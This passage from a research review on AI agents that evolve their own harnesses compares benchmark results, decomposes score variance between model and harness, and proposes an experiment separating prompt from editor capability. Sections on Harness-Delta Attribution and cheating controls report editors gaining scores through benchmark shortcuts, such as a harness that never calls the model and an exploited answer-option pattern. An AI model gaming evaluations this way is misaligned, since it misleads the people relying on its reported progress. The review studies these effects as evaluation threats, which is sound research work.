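| HMMT, February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 70.2 | 90.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified subset, seed harness | 33.3 | 68.3 |
| Same subset, after HGM | 40.0 | 73.3 |
| Same subset, after MGM | 41.7 | 78.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the specialist improved itself less because it was worse at reasoning. In their view, changing the harness is a coding task, but deciding what to change requires the editor to infer why a failure happened and find a general fix. A model that codes well but is bad at diagnosing failures can write a valid edit that addresses the wrong problem.

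The scores hardly support this explanation, though it is plausible and fits Luna's failure. With MGM, the specialist gained five tasks out of 60 and the general model gained six. With HGM, the specialist gained four and the general model gained three. The final scores differ by 36.6 points mainly because the starting scores already differed by 35.

The argument is somewhat stronger when each model's gain is measured against the tasks it initially failed. With MGM, the specialist's net gain was 13% of its 40 failed tasks, while the general model's was 32% of its 19. But a difference of one or two tasks would change these shares considerably, and a single score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points.

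The comparison also doesn't isolate reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 21.5 points higher than the other model on LiveCodeBench and solved twice as many bugs with the seed harness, although Liu and colleagues describe the two models' coding ability as comparable. Better coding could therefore explain a better result just as well as better reasoning could.

The results from these two models suggest that a larger model trained for coding isn't necessarily the better choice for a self-improving agent, but they can't show which of the models' many differences was responsible. Identifying the cause would require having a larger group of models each edit a harness for the same solver, including some models in which strong reasoning and strong coding don't occur together.

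### The changes editors choose to try

*VeRO* (Versioning, Rewards, and Observations; Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed solver. It gives an editor model an agent's code and asks for a better version. The agent always ran on GPT-4.1 mini, which is weaker than any of the editors. This setup keeps the editor's own ability to solve tasks out of the final score, though it isn't strictly self-modification.

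In VeRO, the editor can read the records of earlier tests, change the agent and request a new test. VeRO saves every version, hides the final test data, and prevents the editor from switching the agent to a stronger model. It also limits each editor to eight evaluations, so an editor can't gain an advantage by testing more versions. The version with the best validation score usually becomes the result.

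Ursekar and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and editing setup, running each three times on five benchmarks, for a total of 105 runs. The benchmarks covered mathematics problems, retail customer service, multi-step research tasks, short factual questions, and graduate-level science questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the editor in 75 runs, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex were the editors in 15 each.

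The editors usually changed the prompts and seldom changed the architecture, such as the order of steps or the way the agent handled its tools. This probably wasn't because they lacked known alternatives, since some of them had a library of common agent designs to consult.

The limit of eight evaluations may have made prompts the sensible thing to edit. A new sentence in a prompt is quick to write and rarely stops the agent from running, while a mistake in the control loop could waste an evaluation. One of the seven setups, with 15 runs, also allowed changes only to prompts, tool descriptions and parameters. The preference for prompts may therefore reflect these conditions as well as the editors' ability to think of other changes.

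A narrow range of ideas limits an editor most when the agent's main fault lies outside that range. In a post for Scale AI, where the VeRO researchers work, Siegel (2026) reports that the editors helped where success depended on using tools and organising the work, but not where it depended on the solver's own reasoning. The largest gain in a single run was 19 points, on the research tasks. Editors with a wider range of ideas might have done no better on the science questions if GPT-4.1 mini couldn't answer them.

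Ursekar and colleagues also found that the instructions given to the editor strongly affected how much the results varied and how well the improvements generalised across tasks. This is some of the most direct evidence that prompt design matters. However, these instructions can include advice on good agent design and common mistakes, so better instructions may also give the editor more knowledge. The finding therefore doesn't show that wording alone made the difference.

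### Building a harness from a bare seed

*HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) is a more demanding benchmark that tested six models on building a harness and then improving it. In the creation stage, each model received a few example tasks and a seed harness that could run but scored zero on every benchmark. The seed could interpret the model's output, register tools and keep a log, but it lacked a control loop, rules for using tools, memory of its progress and a way to check its work. Each model built three harnesses for each type of work, including programming, web research, writing and machine learning.

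In the evolution stage, each model had ten rounds to revise its own harness using results from a visible set of tasks. Wu and colleagues then tested each harness on hidden tasks, first with the model that created it as the solver and then with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also recorded how many tokens each harness used, because using far more tokens per task can raise the score.

The table shows the four models with published results for both stages. The creation score measures how well a model performed in the harness it had built. Human-built reference harnesses scored 86.2 on the same measure.

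| Model | Creation score | Gain on visible tasks | Gain on hidden tasks, creator as solver | Gain on hidden tasks, Gemini as solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | +5.9 | +3.8 | −10.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.2 | +13.4 | +3.2 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 44.0 | +13.9 | +1.4 | −1.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a creation score of 55.6, and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro scored 22.8.

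These scores reflect both building and solving skill, because the model that creates the harness also does the tasks. Opus's harness scored 69.3% on SWE-Bench Pro with Opus as the solver and 33.0% with Gemini. The score of Qwen's web research harness rose from 32.3% with Qwen to 49.9% with Gemini, so Qwen had evidently built a more useful harness than its own score suggested. Ranking models by ordinary task scores can therefore misjudge how well they build harnesses.

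Opus's skill at building harnesses also varied with the type of work. Its harnesses scored 84.6 on a writing benchmark, against 83.7 for the human-built reference, and won medals in 32.9% of machine learning competitions, against 24.0% for the reference. On web research, they scored 52.4%, against 92.2% for the reference. Part of such a gap may come from the solver, the model that runs the harness, because the reference score depends on it too.

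In the evolution stage, when each creator was also the solver, the models ranked in the same order by gains on hidden tasks as by creation scores. This is some evidence for the capability view. However, two unrelated rankings of four models would match exactly one time in 24, and the hidden gains differ by only three points. The order also does not hold when Gemini is the solver.

The models' gains on visible tasks were in exactly the opposite order to their gains on hidden tasks. DeepSeek and Qwen improved most on the visible tasks and least on the hidden ones. They had more room to improve, but they may also have fixed faults specific to the visible tasks. An editor that can't tell a general improvement from one specific to the visible tasks will overestimate its progress, even if it writes code well.

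The models' choice of a final version suggests the same difficulty. Only two of the nine versions that the models declared final matched the best result they had reached on the hidden tasks. That count exaggerates the difficulty, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck and even a perfect judge would often miss it. It is still a reason not to let an editor decide alone when it has finished.

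People also struggle to judge edits. Lin et al.'s paper on AHE lists this among the main obstacles to automating harness design, because it is hard to trace the next round's results to a particular edit.

Unlike the editors in VeRO, those in HarnessDev did not favor changing prompts. Of the 64 version changes that Wu and colleagues examined, 58 altered the control flow and 37 altered the tools. The models were newer, and they were revising code they had written themselves, starting from a seed that lacked a control loop. So a preference for prompts is not a fixed trait of language models. The models may still have overlooked a whole type of improvement, since only four of the 64 changes affected how the harness stored its state, the kind of code that Luna got wrong. Only one of the 18 harnesses built for programming saved its progress at regular intervals.

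### Measuring the ability to edit

Benchmarks of this kind need tasks on which a better harness makes a visible difference. If the solver's strength decides nearly every result, good and bad editors will get similar scores. *Evo-Bench* (2026) requires its tasks to be sensitive to the harness. It first evolves a varied set of harnesses on auxiliary tasks, then uses them to construct the benchmark.

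But an editor may also raise a score without much understanding. *Doc2Harness* (2026) makes this objection to a group of studies that includes VeRO. Measuring an editor by the gain on downstream tasks can't separate editing skill from the benefit of a longer search at test time. An editor that tries many blind changes and keeps the one that scores best may do as well as an editor that understood the fault.

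Capping evaluations, as VeRO does, makes the comparison between editors fairer but doesn't show how much of each editor's gain came from understanding. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) therefore compares harness evolution with simpler methods that use a similar budget, and tests the evolved harnesses on held-out tasks. A useful baseline for measuring diagnosis would be the same editor with the same number of attempts but no run records. If the editor gained no more with the records than without them, its score would reflect repeated guessing more than an ability to find faults.

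## How much of a score belongs to the model and how much to the harness

A benchmark always tests a model and a harness together, but researchers can estimate how much each contributes by running several models in several harnesses and comparing the average scores. For coding agents, the estimated effect of the harness ranges from almost nothing to nearly as much as the model's. Researchers used different models and harnesses in these studies and calculated the effect in different ways.

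### Splitting a score into its parts

Let y be the average score of model m in harness h over one run through a set of tasks. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, use the standard decomposition

y = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε

- μ is the average over all models, harnesses and runs.
- α_m, the model effect, is the difference between μ and the model's average over all the harnesses.
- β_h, the harness effect, is the difference between μ and the harness's average over all the models.
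- γ_mh, the interaction, is what remains of the pair's average after subtracting μ, α_m and β_h. It is positive if the harness suits this model better than it suits the others.
- ε, the run-to-run variation, is the difference between one run and the pair's average over repeated runs.

If every model runs in the same harness, the harness effect β_h shifts all their scores equally and can't change their order, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out. The interaction between model and harness can change the order. Estimating the noise, ε, requires repeated runs, and without them noise can look like an interaction. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer service tasks by up to 0.267 (four tasks), but the noise in a single trial was 0.133 (two tasks).

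Four averages from Xu's experiment on five benchmarks show how the calculation works.

| | Seed harness | Codex | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.69 | 59.56 | 57.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.47 | 54.77 | 50.62 |
| Average | 51.08 | 57.17 | 54.12 |

Sol's average is 7.0 points higher than Luna's, so the model effects are +3.5 and −3.5. Codex's average is 6.1 points higher than the seed's, so the harness effects are +3.0 and −3.0. If these effects were additive, Luna's score in Codex would be the overall average of 54.1 − 3.5 + 3.0, or 53.7. Luna scored 54.8, so the interaction for this pair is 1.1. The interaction also appears as a 4.4-point difference in gains, since Codex added 8.3 points for Luna and 3.9 for Sol.

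If we square the effects and add the squares over all four cells, the model accounts for 54% of the variance, the harness for 41% and the interaction for 5%. We have only one average per pair, so ε remains unknown. Xu's 95% interval for the gain is −0.4 to 8.2 for Sol and 4.1 to 12.6 for Luna. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for their difference would be about −1.6 to 10.5, so the interaction could be zero.

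The results also differ widely across the five benchmarks in the average. On GAIA2, which simulates phone apps, Sol rose from 43 to 53 with Codex and Luna from 43 to 51, so almost all the variance comes from the harness. On the banking benchmark, Sol fell from 51 to 46 and Luna rose from 28 to 32, so almost all the variance comes from the model.

Replacing Codex with the harness that each model evolved for itself gives a very different answer.

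| Harnesses compared | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and Codex | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| Seed and the model's own | 83% | 1% | 16% |

The harness effect is an average over the models, so Sol's gain of 5.0 points in its own harness and Luna's loss of 9.2 partly cancel, and the harness share nearly disappears. The second comparison is also harder to interpret, because "the model's own harness" is a different program for each model.

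### Coding agents in different harnesses

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Its token figures include failed attempts, so they measure how many tokens a developer would use for each success.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tasks solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
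|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and the interval for the 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18. A second table in the paper lists slightly fewer solved tasks for some pairs, which would make the largest difference 10 points. Tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold.

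The 40-fold figure may partly reflect how tokens were counted. Vats and Golev used Goose's own reported total, but added up prompt, completion and cached tokens for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Goose's total works out at about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, which seems too few because agents normally resend their instructions and history on every turn. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which were counted the same way, differ only 1.4-fold with Qwen and 1.8-fold with MiniMax. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in accounting may contribute to the gap.

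All three harnesses also had nearly the same system prompt. This makes the comparison fairer, but it removes a source of difference between harnesses that self-modifying agents often edit.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared harnesses on 642 tasks from a corrected release of SWE-Bench Pro. Unlike mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode have dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing files.

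| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7%, the harness 0.3% and the interaction 0.4%. The other 65% was variation among individual attempts that none of these factors explained.

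GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had less than five points left to gain, so the harness had little room to raise their scores. That ceiling doesn't fully explain why their scores differed so little between harnesses, because GLM-5.3 also solved 43 or 44 of the 51 hardest tasks in every harness. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, solved 21 of those tasks in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. Both harnesses have dedicated file tools, so the presence of such tools can't explain Inkling's difference.

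The harness also affected token use in this study, though much less than in the other one. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses.

Public leaderboards show much larger differences between harnesses. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed published SWE-bench results without running any models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified across nine harnesses, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The range for Claude 4 Sonnet across eight harnesses was 19.8 points.

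They also fitted a statistical model with no interaction between harness and model to 20 pairs drawn from ten harnesses and seven models. The estimated harness effects spanned 37.6 points and the model effects 47.9. The fit explains 98.9% of the variance, but a close fit is expected when 16 numbers are estimated from 20 averages. The separate tests for an interaction are more informative. Six of the nine found one after correction for multiple testing, and in two comparisons the harness that was better for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was worse for GPT-4o.

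The data are observational, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the harness caused the differences. Each team chose its own model and harness and tuned them together, so a harness's score also reflects the team's effort. Only 61 of the 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified name a single usable model. A harness can also change while its name stays the same. For example, three entries that list the same harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

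### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the model's share is calculated. Dan and colleagues divided up the variance of individual attempts, each of which either succeeds or fails. Even a large difference between models explains little of that variance, because task difficulty and luck decide most single attempts. If one model solves 85% of tasks and another 95%, the choice of model explains only 2.8% of the variance.

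Wang and colleagues instead averaged each run over all its tasks before dividing up the variance. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, three times each, on medical work such as finding facts in patient records. The model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and run-to-run variation for 18%. The same calculation on Dan and colleagues' nine averages gives 80% for the model, 9% for the harness and 11% for the interaction. Averaging therefore raises the harness share from 0.3% to 9% for the same results, although these shares still include some noise.

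The shares also depend on which models researchers include. Wang and colleagues measured how much scores vary between harnesses with the model fixed, and divided that by how much they vary between models with the harness fixed. For finding facts in long patient histories, the ratio was 0.64 with all five models, meaning that changing the harness affected scores less than changing the model. With only three of the models, the ratio rose to 1.45, and changing the harness had the larger effect.

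The estimated harness effect can depend even more on which harnesses are compared. On Xu's five benchmarks outside the editing process, Sol averaged 58.5 in the seed, 70.9 in the harness it had evolved and 71.2 in Codex. Comparing the evolved harness with Codex gives a harness effect of 0.3 points, while comparing it with the seed gives 12.5. The difference comes mainly from long command outputs, which stopped the seed in 65 web research runs but which Codex and the evolved harness both handle.

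Wang and colleagues measured the effect of one such basic part, the code that summarises old history, by building a harness in which they could switch it off. Without it, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on browser tasks fell from 0.44 to 0.05, because the history outgrew the input limit in 67 of 72 runs. They had deliberately set that limit low. With the models' full input limits, the finished harnesses needed to summarise in only 2% to 5% of runs, so the same code can be almost irrelevant in an experiment with a higher limit.

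Poor integration with a benchmark can have a similar effect. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

Once the basic parts of a harness work, further engineering often adds little for strong models. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), Sol and Claude Opus 5 each solved 75.5% of 53 tasks in the minimal mini-SWE-agent harness, while Sol solved 73.6% in Codex and Opus solved 69.8% in Claude Code. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of harness effects.

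Older models show larger differences between harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists published SWE-bench Verified results in which GPT-4o scores between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the harness, while Gemini 3 Pro scores 74.2% and 76.2%. The list isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests why the leaderboard data, which go back to 2023, show larger harness effects than the recent experiments.

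The range of scores also tends to grow as more harnesses are tested. For scores drawn from the same normal distribution, the expected range for nine harnesses is about 1.8 times that for three. The 29.8-point range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore not directly comparable with ranges from experiments with three harnesses.

Switching between finished harnesses can change one model's score a lot even when the average change across models is small. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models in mini-SWE-agent and three other harnesses, including Codex and OpenHands. No model scored higher in any of the three than in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6 scored the same in OpenHands as in mini-SWE-agent, but GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29.3 points lower in Codex.

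### Tracing the gain from an evolved harness

The decomposition gives the size of a harness effect but not its source. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the gain from an evolved harness between benchmark-specific shortcuts, extra computation and everything else.

Their method needs two additional test runs. An AI agent prepares both, and a person reviews its choices. For the first run, the seed harness h₀ receives as much computation per task as the evolved harness h′ uses, for instance through repeated attempts. Call this version h₀⁺. For the second, the agent searches h′ for shortcuts and disables them with the smallest possible changes, which gives h′⁻. With S for the score on the tasks used in the search, the three parts are

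T = S(h₀⁺) − S(h₀), the gain from computation

O = S(h′) − S(h′⁻), the gain from shortcuts, or overfitting

G = S(h′⁻) − S(h₀⁺), the remainder

The separate contributions add up to the full gain, S(h′) − S(h₀). In one case, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved 13 more of 48 search tasks from SWE-bench Verified with an evolved harness. Three of the 13 came from a rule warning against large patches, because successful fixes in this benchmark are usually short. Three came from extra computation, since the evolved harness called the model 1.44 times as often. The remaining seven came from other changes, including a message that notified the solver when a command hadn't changed any file.

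Ding and colleagues examined 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted on average for 54% of the gain and computation for 14%, but these shares differed sharply between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Combinations | Shortcuts | Computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
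| LiveMath (advanced mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

For the smallest solver on ALFWorld, the search produced a 503-line harness that never called the model. The harness used fixed lists of where objects usually are and what to do with them, and it completed every task used in the search and 93.3% of the held-out tasks. The model contributed nothing to this score, so any other model would have had the same result.

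The shortcut on LiveMath was to choose the answer option claiming that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. This option appeared in 21 of the 35 search questions and 53 of the 124 test questions, and it was correct every time, so held-out questions from this benchmark couldn't expose the shortcut. All three search methods found it.

This casts doubt on Xue and Yang's earlier comparison, which also used a LiveMath test with 124 final questions and included SkillOpt, one of the three search methods. If the questions were the same, much of what Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-5.5 gained there from their own edits could come from the one answer option. That would weaken the evidence that a good procedure can replace a strong editor.

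The 90% remainder for coding can include lucky scores as well as real improvement. Two of the five evolved harnesses for SWE-bench Verified had a remainder of 100% and still scored below the seed on held-out tasks. Their gains had been only four and six tasks out of 48, and the search had picked the best-scoring version. A lucky score is neither a shortcut nor extra computation, so this method counts it in the remainder. Ding and colleagues therefore treat G as an upper limit on lasting improvement.

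The estimated effect of computation also depends on how researchers combine repeated attempts. If they count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the grader picks out the correct attempt, which an agent in ordinary use would have to do itself. This can make extra attempts look more useful than they are.

A validation set reduced the problem but didn't solve it. With Meta-Harness, choosing the final version by validation score instead of search score improved held-out results in 10 of 16 combinations and worsened them in the other six.

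### The missing editor

None of these methods measures how well a model can edit a harness. In the decomposition, α_m reflects how well model m solves tasks, and β_h reflects how useful a finished harness h is to the average model. The equation has no term for the editor or the procedure that produced the harness. Vats and Golev, and Dan and colleagues, both compared existing products, so even a harness share of zero in their data would not mean that all models write equally good harnesses.

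The interaction between model and harness does not measure how well a model edits its harness. Luna's positive interaction with Codex shows how much Luna benefits, as a solver, from a harness it didn't write. Its negative interaction with the harness it wrote could come from bad edits, poor use of them, or both, because no other model ran in that harness.

Harness-Delta Attribution starts from harnesses that a model wrote, but Claude Opus 4.8 was the editor in all 25 combinations, so the differences in the results come from the solvers, benchmarks, search methods and chance. A weaker editor might have missed the LiveMath shortcut, or found only that shortcut.

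## An experiment that would separate prompt from capability

An editor may fail because of its ability or its instructions, and researchers can separate these causes only by varying both in one experiment. No published study has done this with agents that edit their own code, but different groups have varied the editor, the solver or the procedure. The design proposed here combines their methods, and nobody has carried it out.

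### What the experiment would vary

The full design crosses four factors, so that every setting of one occurs with every setting of the others.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Editor | Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3-Flash, GLM-5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Solver | Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Update prompt | One that encourages bold changes, one that asks for small changes, one tuned for each editor |
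| Acceptance gate | Keep any harness that runs, or keep an edit only if its measured gain exceeds the noise |

All six editors have already appeared in published improvement loops. The bold wording could come from Xu, and the cautious wording from Lin and colleagues, who compared seven editors. Everything else stays the same, including the seed harness, the run records, the editable parts and the number of rounds. The experiment has 108 combinations, and in 18 of them the editor and the solver are the same model, which makes them strict self-modification.

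Earlier studies each held one factor fixed. Lin and colleagues paired editors with solvers but gave every editor the same prompt. Xue and Yang tested three editors under two procedures, but with only one solver. The experiment would also need to vary the factors in combination, because a prompt might help weak editors and make no difference to strong ones.

The stricter gate requires knowing how much a score varies by chance. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Live-SWE-agent, measured this in *RRSI* by repeatedly testing the seed harness before any editing. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they set the noise level at three successes in 178 attempts. An edit that gained no more than this got no credit for its score and needed another justification, such as using fewer tokens.

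Researchers also have to measure the editors' capability before the first run. If they ranked the models afterwards by how well their edits worked, capability would seem to explain the results whatever happened. Xu measured capability by the score in a production harness, on which Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash were nearly equal, although Luna's edits did far more harm. It would be better to record both each editor's task score in one human-written harness and its score on a fault-finding test. For the test, researchers would plant known faults in working harnesses, give the editor the run records and count how many faults it identified. If the gains correlated only with the fault-finding score, capability would matter, but the relevant ability would be narrower than skill at solving tasks.

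Each repetition should be a whole evolution run, with a fresh start from the seed, every round of editing, and a test of the final harness on held-out tasks. Repeating only the test isn't enough, because the same edits affect every attempt with a given harness. If Luna writes code in the first round that deletes messages, a thousand attempts with the final harness would only give a more precise measurement of the effect of that one accident.

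The experiment has to count every run that starts, including those in which the editor never produces working code. Xue and Yang treated invalid actions as failures. Xu gave an editor further attempts when its editing session failed. This is fair only if every editor has the same limit and the run still counts when all the attempts fail. Xia and colleagues tested the seed and the evolved harness during the same period, so that a change in the provider's service couldn't be mistaken for a gain.

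### The threshold as a crossing point

Let c be the editor's capability on the scale fixed in advance. The expected gain for solver f under prompt and procedure p is

G(c, f, p) = E[S(f, h′) − S(f, h₀)],

where E is the average over many evolution runs and held-out tasks. The threshold c*(p) is the value of c at which this expected gain crosses zero:

G(c*(p), f, p) = 0

Suppose three editors have capabilities of 40, 50 and 60, and their average gains under one prompt are −4, −1 and +2 points. A straight line between the last two results crosses zero at a capability of about 53. If another prompt raises every gain by three points, the crossing moves to about 43, so the better prompt lowers the required capability by ten points.

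The precision of c*(p) depends on the slope of the curve:

error in c*(p) ≈ error in the gain / slope

In this example, the gain rises by 0.3 points for each point of capability, so an error of one point in the gain shifts the threshold by 3.3 points. With a slope of 0.05, the same error would shift it by 20 points. Lin and colleagues found that the average gains from Qwen3.5-9B's and Claude Opus 4.6's edits differed by only half a point. On a curve that flat, researchers couldn't locate a threshold precisely enough to be useful.

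With a strict gate, the curve may be flat at zero for weak editors and never become negative, because an editor whose proposals all fail the gate keeps the seed harness and gains exactly zero. In that case, c*(p) should be the capability at which the gain first exceeds a preset margin, such as one point.

The competing views make different predictions about c*(p):

- On the capability view, it stays in about the same place whatever the prompt and gate.
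- On the procedure view, it moves a long way, perhaps past several of the models on the scale. If the wording of the prompt is enough to move it, prompt design matters in the narrow sense. If only the gate moves it, the rest of the procedure matters more.
- If editing and using a harness are separate abilities, c*(p) depends on the solver.

Under the elicitation view, every editor should produce a smaller gain when the seed harness already lets the solver perform at its best.

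Xue and Yang's experiment already gives two rough estimates of the threshold. On LiveMath, the threshold was below the 4-billion-parameter editor under the fixed SkillOpt procedure, but between the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter editors when the editors had to organise their own work. On SearchQA, it was between these two editors under both procedures.

So the threshold moved on one benchmark and may have stayed the same on the other. But each result comes from a single run, and the LiveMath gains may depend on the answer-option shortcut that Ding and colleagues found. Xue and Yang also point out that they compared whole ways of organising the work, which differed in more than prompt wording.

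In *Evo-Bench*, nine editors worked on a harness for the same solver, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and all of them improved its held-out score, by 6.2 to 16.6 points. Any capability threshold for improvement must therefore be below the weakest of the nine. The seed partly explains this. It had only a shell tool and a tool for submitting answers, and it scored 11.7 on web search tasks, where the editors added 12.5 to 34.8 points. On office tasks, the changes ranged from −0.6 to +3.3 points and did not follow the overall ranking. An experiment meant to find a threshold needs a seed that some editors fail to improve, such as Xu's 49-line file.

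Other curves may cross zero twice. A strong editor may attempt ambitious rewrites that a weaker one would avoid, or it may have little left to gain when it is also the solver. Lin and colleagues found that gains rose and then fell as the solver's ability increased on two of their three benchmarks. Fitting a curve that can only rise would hide this pattern, so researchers should plot the result for every editor and report each range of capability in which the gain is positive.

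An editor's changes can also raise one solver's score and lower another's. Evo-Bench paired two of its editors with three solvers and ran the evolution again for each pair. With Qwen3.7-Max as the editor, scores on general agent tasks rose by 12.5 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 11.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but fell from 73.4 to 46.9 for GLM-5.2. When GLM-5.2 edited its own harness, its score rose to 80.3. Each pair had one run and 64 test tasks of this type, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the result is a good reason to include several solvers.

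### Controls

A prompt written for one model can put another at a disadvantage. This may have happened in STOP, where the researchers chose the seed prompt for its effect on GPT-4. To avoid this, researchers could write 20 update prompts in advance and give each editor one short trial with every prompt, on tasks they don't use again. Each editor's full runs would then use the prompt that worked best in its trials. Every editor's prompt would come from the same set of 20, so nobody could add extra advice for a model they favoured.

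The tuning budget has to be equal as well. An equal number of trials is easier to interpret than an equal budget in dollars, as long as researchers also report the cost. In Evo-Bench, the editor's own cost ranged from less than $1 to more than $500 per run, so equal spending would give the cheapest editor hundreds of times as many trials as the most expensive. Researchers should also test each editor with the prompts chosen for the others. The results would show whether the best prompt depends on the model or whether one prompt works best for both Luna and Sol.

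Running finished harnesses with different solvers would separate the ability to write a harness from the ability to use one, and would require only more test runs, not more editing. Xia and colleagues did this on a small scale with a harness that had evolved with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the solver. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it raised that model's score from 64.6% to 78.7% and the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 11.2% to 14.6%. The smaller gain is about three tasks out of 89. The proposed experiment would also run harnesses written by weak editors with strong solvers. If those harnesses worked well with strong solvers but failed with the models that wrote them, the problem would be in using the harness.

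To find out whether a weak editor fails at diagnosing faults or at coding repairs, researchers could give it a correct diagnosis. They could tell Luna, for instance, that its code deletes the user's request when it shortens the conversation history. They would first have to confirm the diagnosis by repairing the fault themselves and checking that the score rose. If Luna then wrote a working repair, it had lacked the ability to diagnose the fault, which a better procedure could supply. If Luna still failed, better run records alone would probably not have been enough. Success would not show that Luna could improve itself without being given the diagnosis.

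In the nearest precedent, Yang and colleagues gave the small model GPT-OSS-20B structured reports of failures. They argue that the reports made editing simple enough for the model to match stronger editors, but they tested this with only one solver in one programming language. A more direct test of their explanation would give the same editor correct diagnoses, incorrect diagnoses or none, and compare the results.

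The arms without a correct diagnosis should contain unrelated text of the same length as the diagnosis, because a longer prompt can change a model's behaviour regardless of its content. Researchers should run a similar control for the harness by replacing each accepted edit with irrelevant instructions or inactive code of equal length. This would show how much of a gain or loss comes from the content of the edits, and how often the gate accepts edits that do nothing.

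The results for TTHE (Test-Time Harness Evolution), one of the systems that Xia and colleagues tested, suggest why length matters. TTHE added about 8,500 words of instructions to a harness for legal work, including about 1,000 words that apply only to documents with tracked changes. On three other benchmarks, the solver scored 1.7 points lower on average with this harness than with the seed. Xia and colleagues attribute the drop to instructions that were useless on those benchmarks but still took up space in every run. That explanation currently rests on reading the harness, and the irrelevant-edit control could test it.

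A human-written harness shows whether the seed had room to improve. In Evo-Bench, a set of human-written harnesses scored 47.5, against 29.7 for the seed and 46.3 for the best evolved harness, so an editor that gains nothing there has missed an available improvement. If the human-written harness is no better than the seed, a zero gain is weak evidence about the editor. Using the human-written harness as a second seed would also test the elicitation view, because the model should have less unused ability left to draw out.

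Finally, researchers need to set a rule for handling cheating before they see the scores, because deciding case by case afterwards can bias the result unintentionally. Xu's rule is a good model. Every task description forbade copying published solutions, and the reference answers and grading tests entered the environment only after the agent had finished. A script then searched the run records for suspicious behaviour, other agents checked each case it flagged, and confirmed cheating scored zero. Xu found no confirmed cases in the reported results.

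The harness edits need a rule too, since an editor can write answers or facts about the grader into the code. Xia and colleagues had a model read each proposed change and reject those tied to the benchmark. In their coding experiment, it screened 38 candidates and rejected only one, because the edit changed a different component from the one declared. Either almost all the proposals were clean or the model missed some. Researchers could measure its accuracy by adding edits known to contain answers. They would also have to decide borderline cases in advance, such as whether to allow a rule against editing test files, which accounted for many of the gains Yang and colleagues reported.

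### Why held-out tasks should include other benchmarks

Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement (RRSI) restricts the search for better harnesses. A candidate may contain up to three or four edits in early rounds but only one by the end. The loop also limits how many more tokens an edit may use. In the coding experiment, an edit that brought seven more successes in 178 attempts could use up to 185% more tokens, while one that brought one more success could use only 35% more. If changes to one part of the harness bring no gain for several rounds, the loop prompts the editor to remove them.

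Xia and colleagues compared RRSI with four other methods on Harvey LAB, the legal benchmark that Geng and Liu used. Claude Opus 4.8 was the solver throughout. They evolved each harness on 120 tasks, then tested it on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three different benchmarks of office and professional work.

| Method | Tasks used for evolution | Other tasks from Harvey LAB | Average on three other benchmarks |
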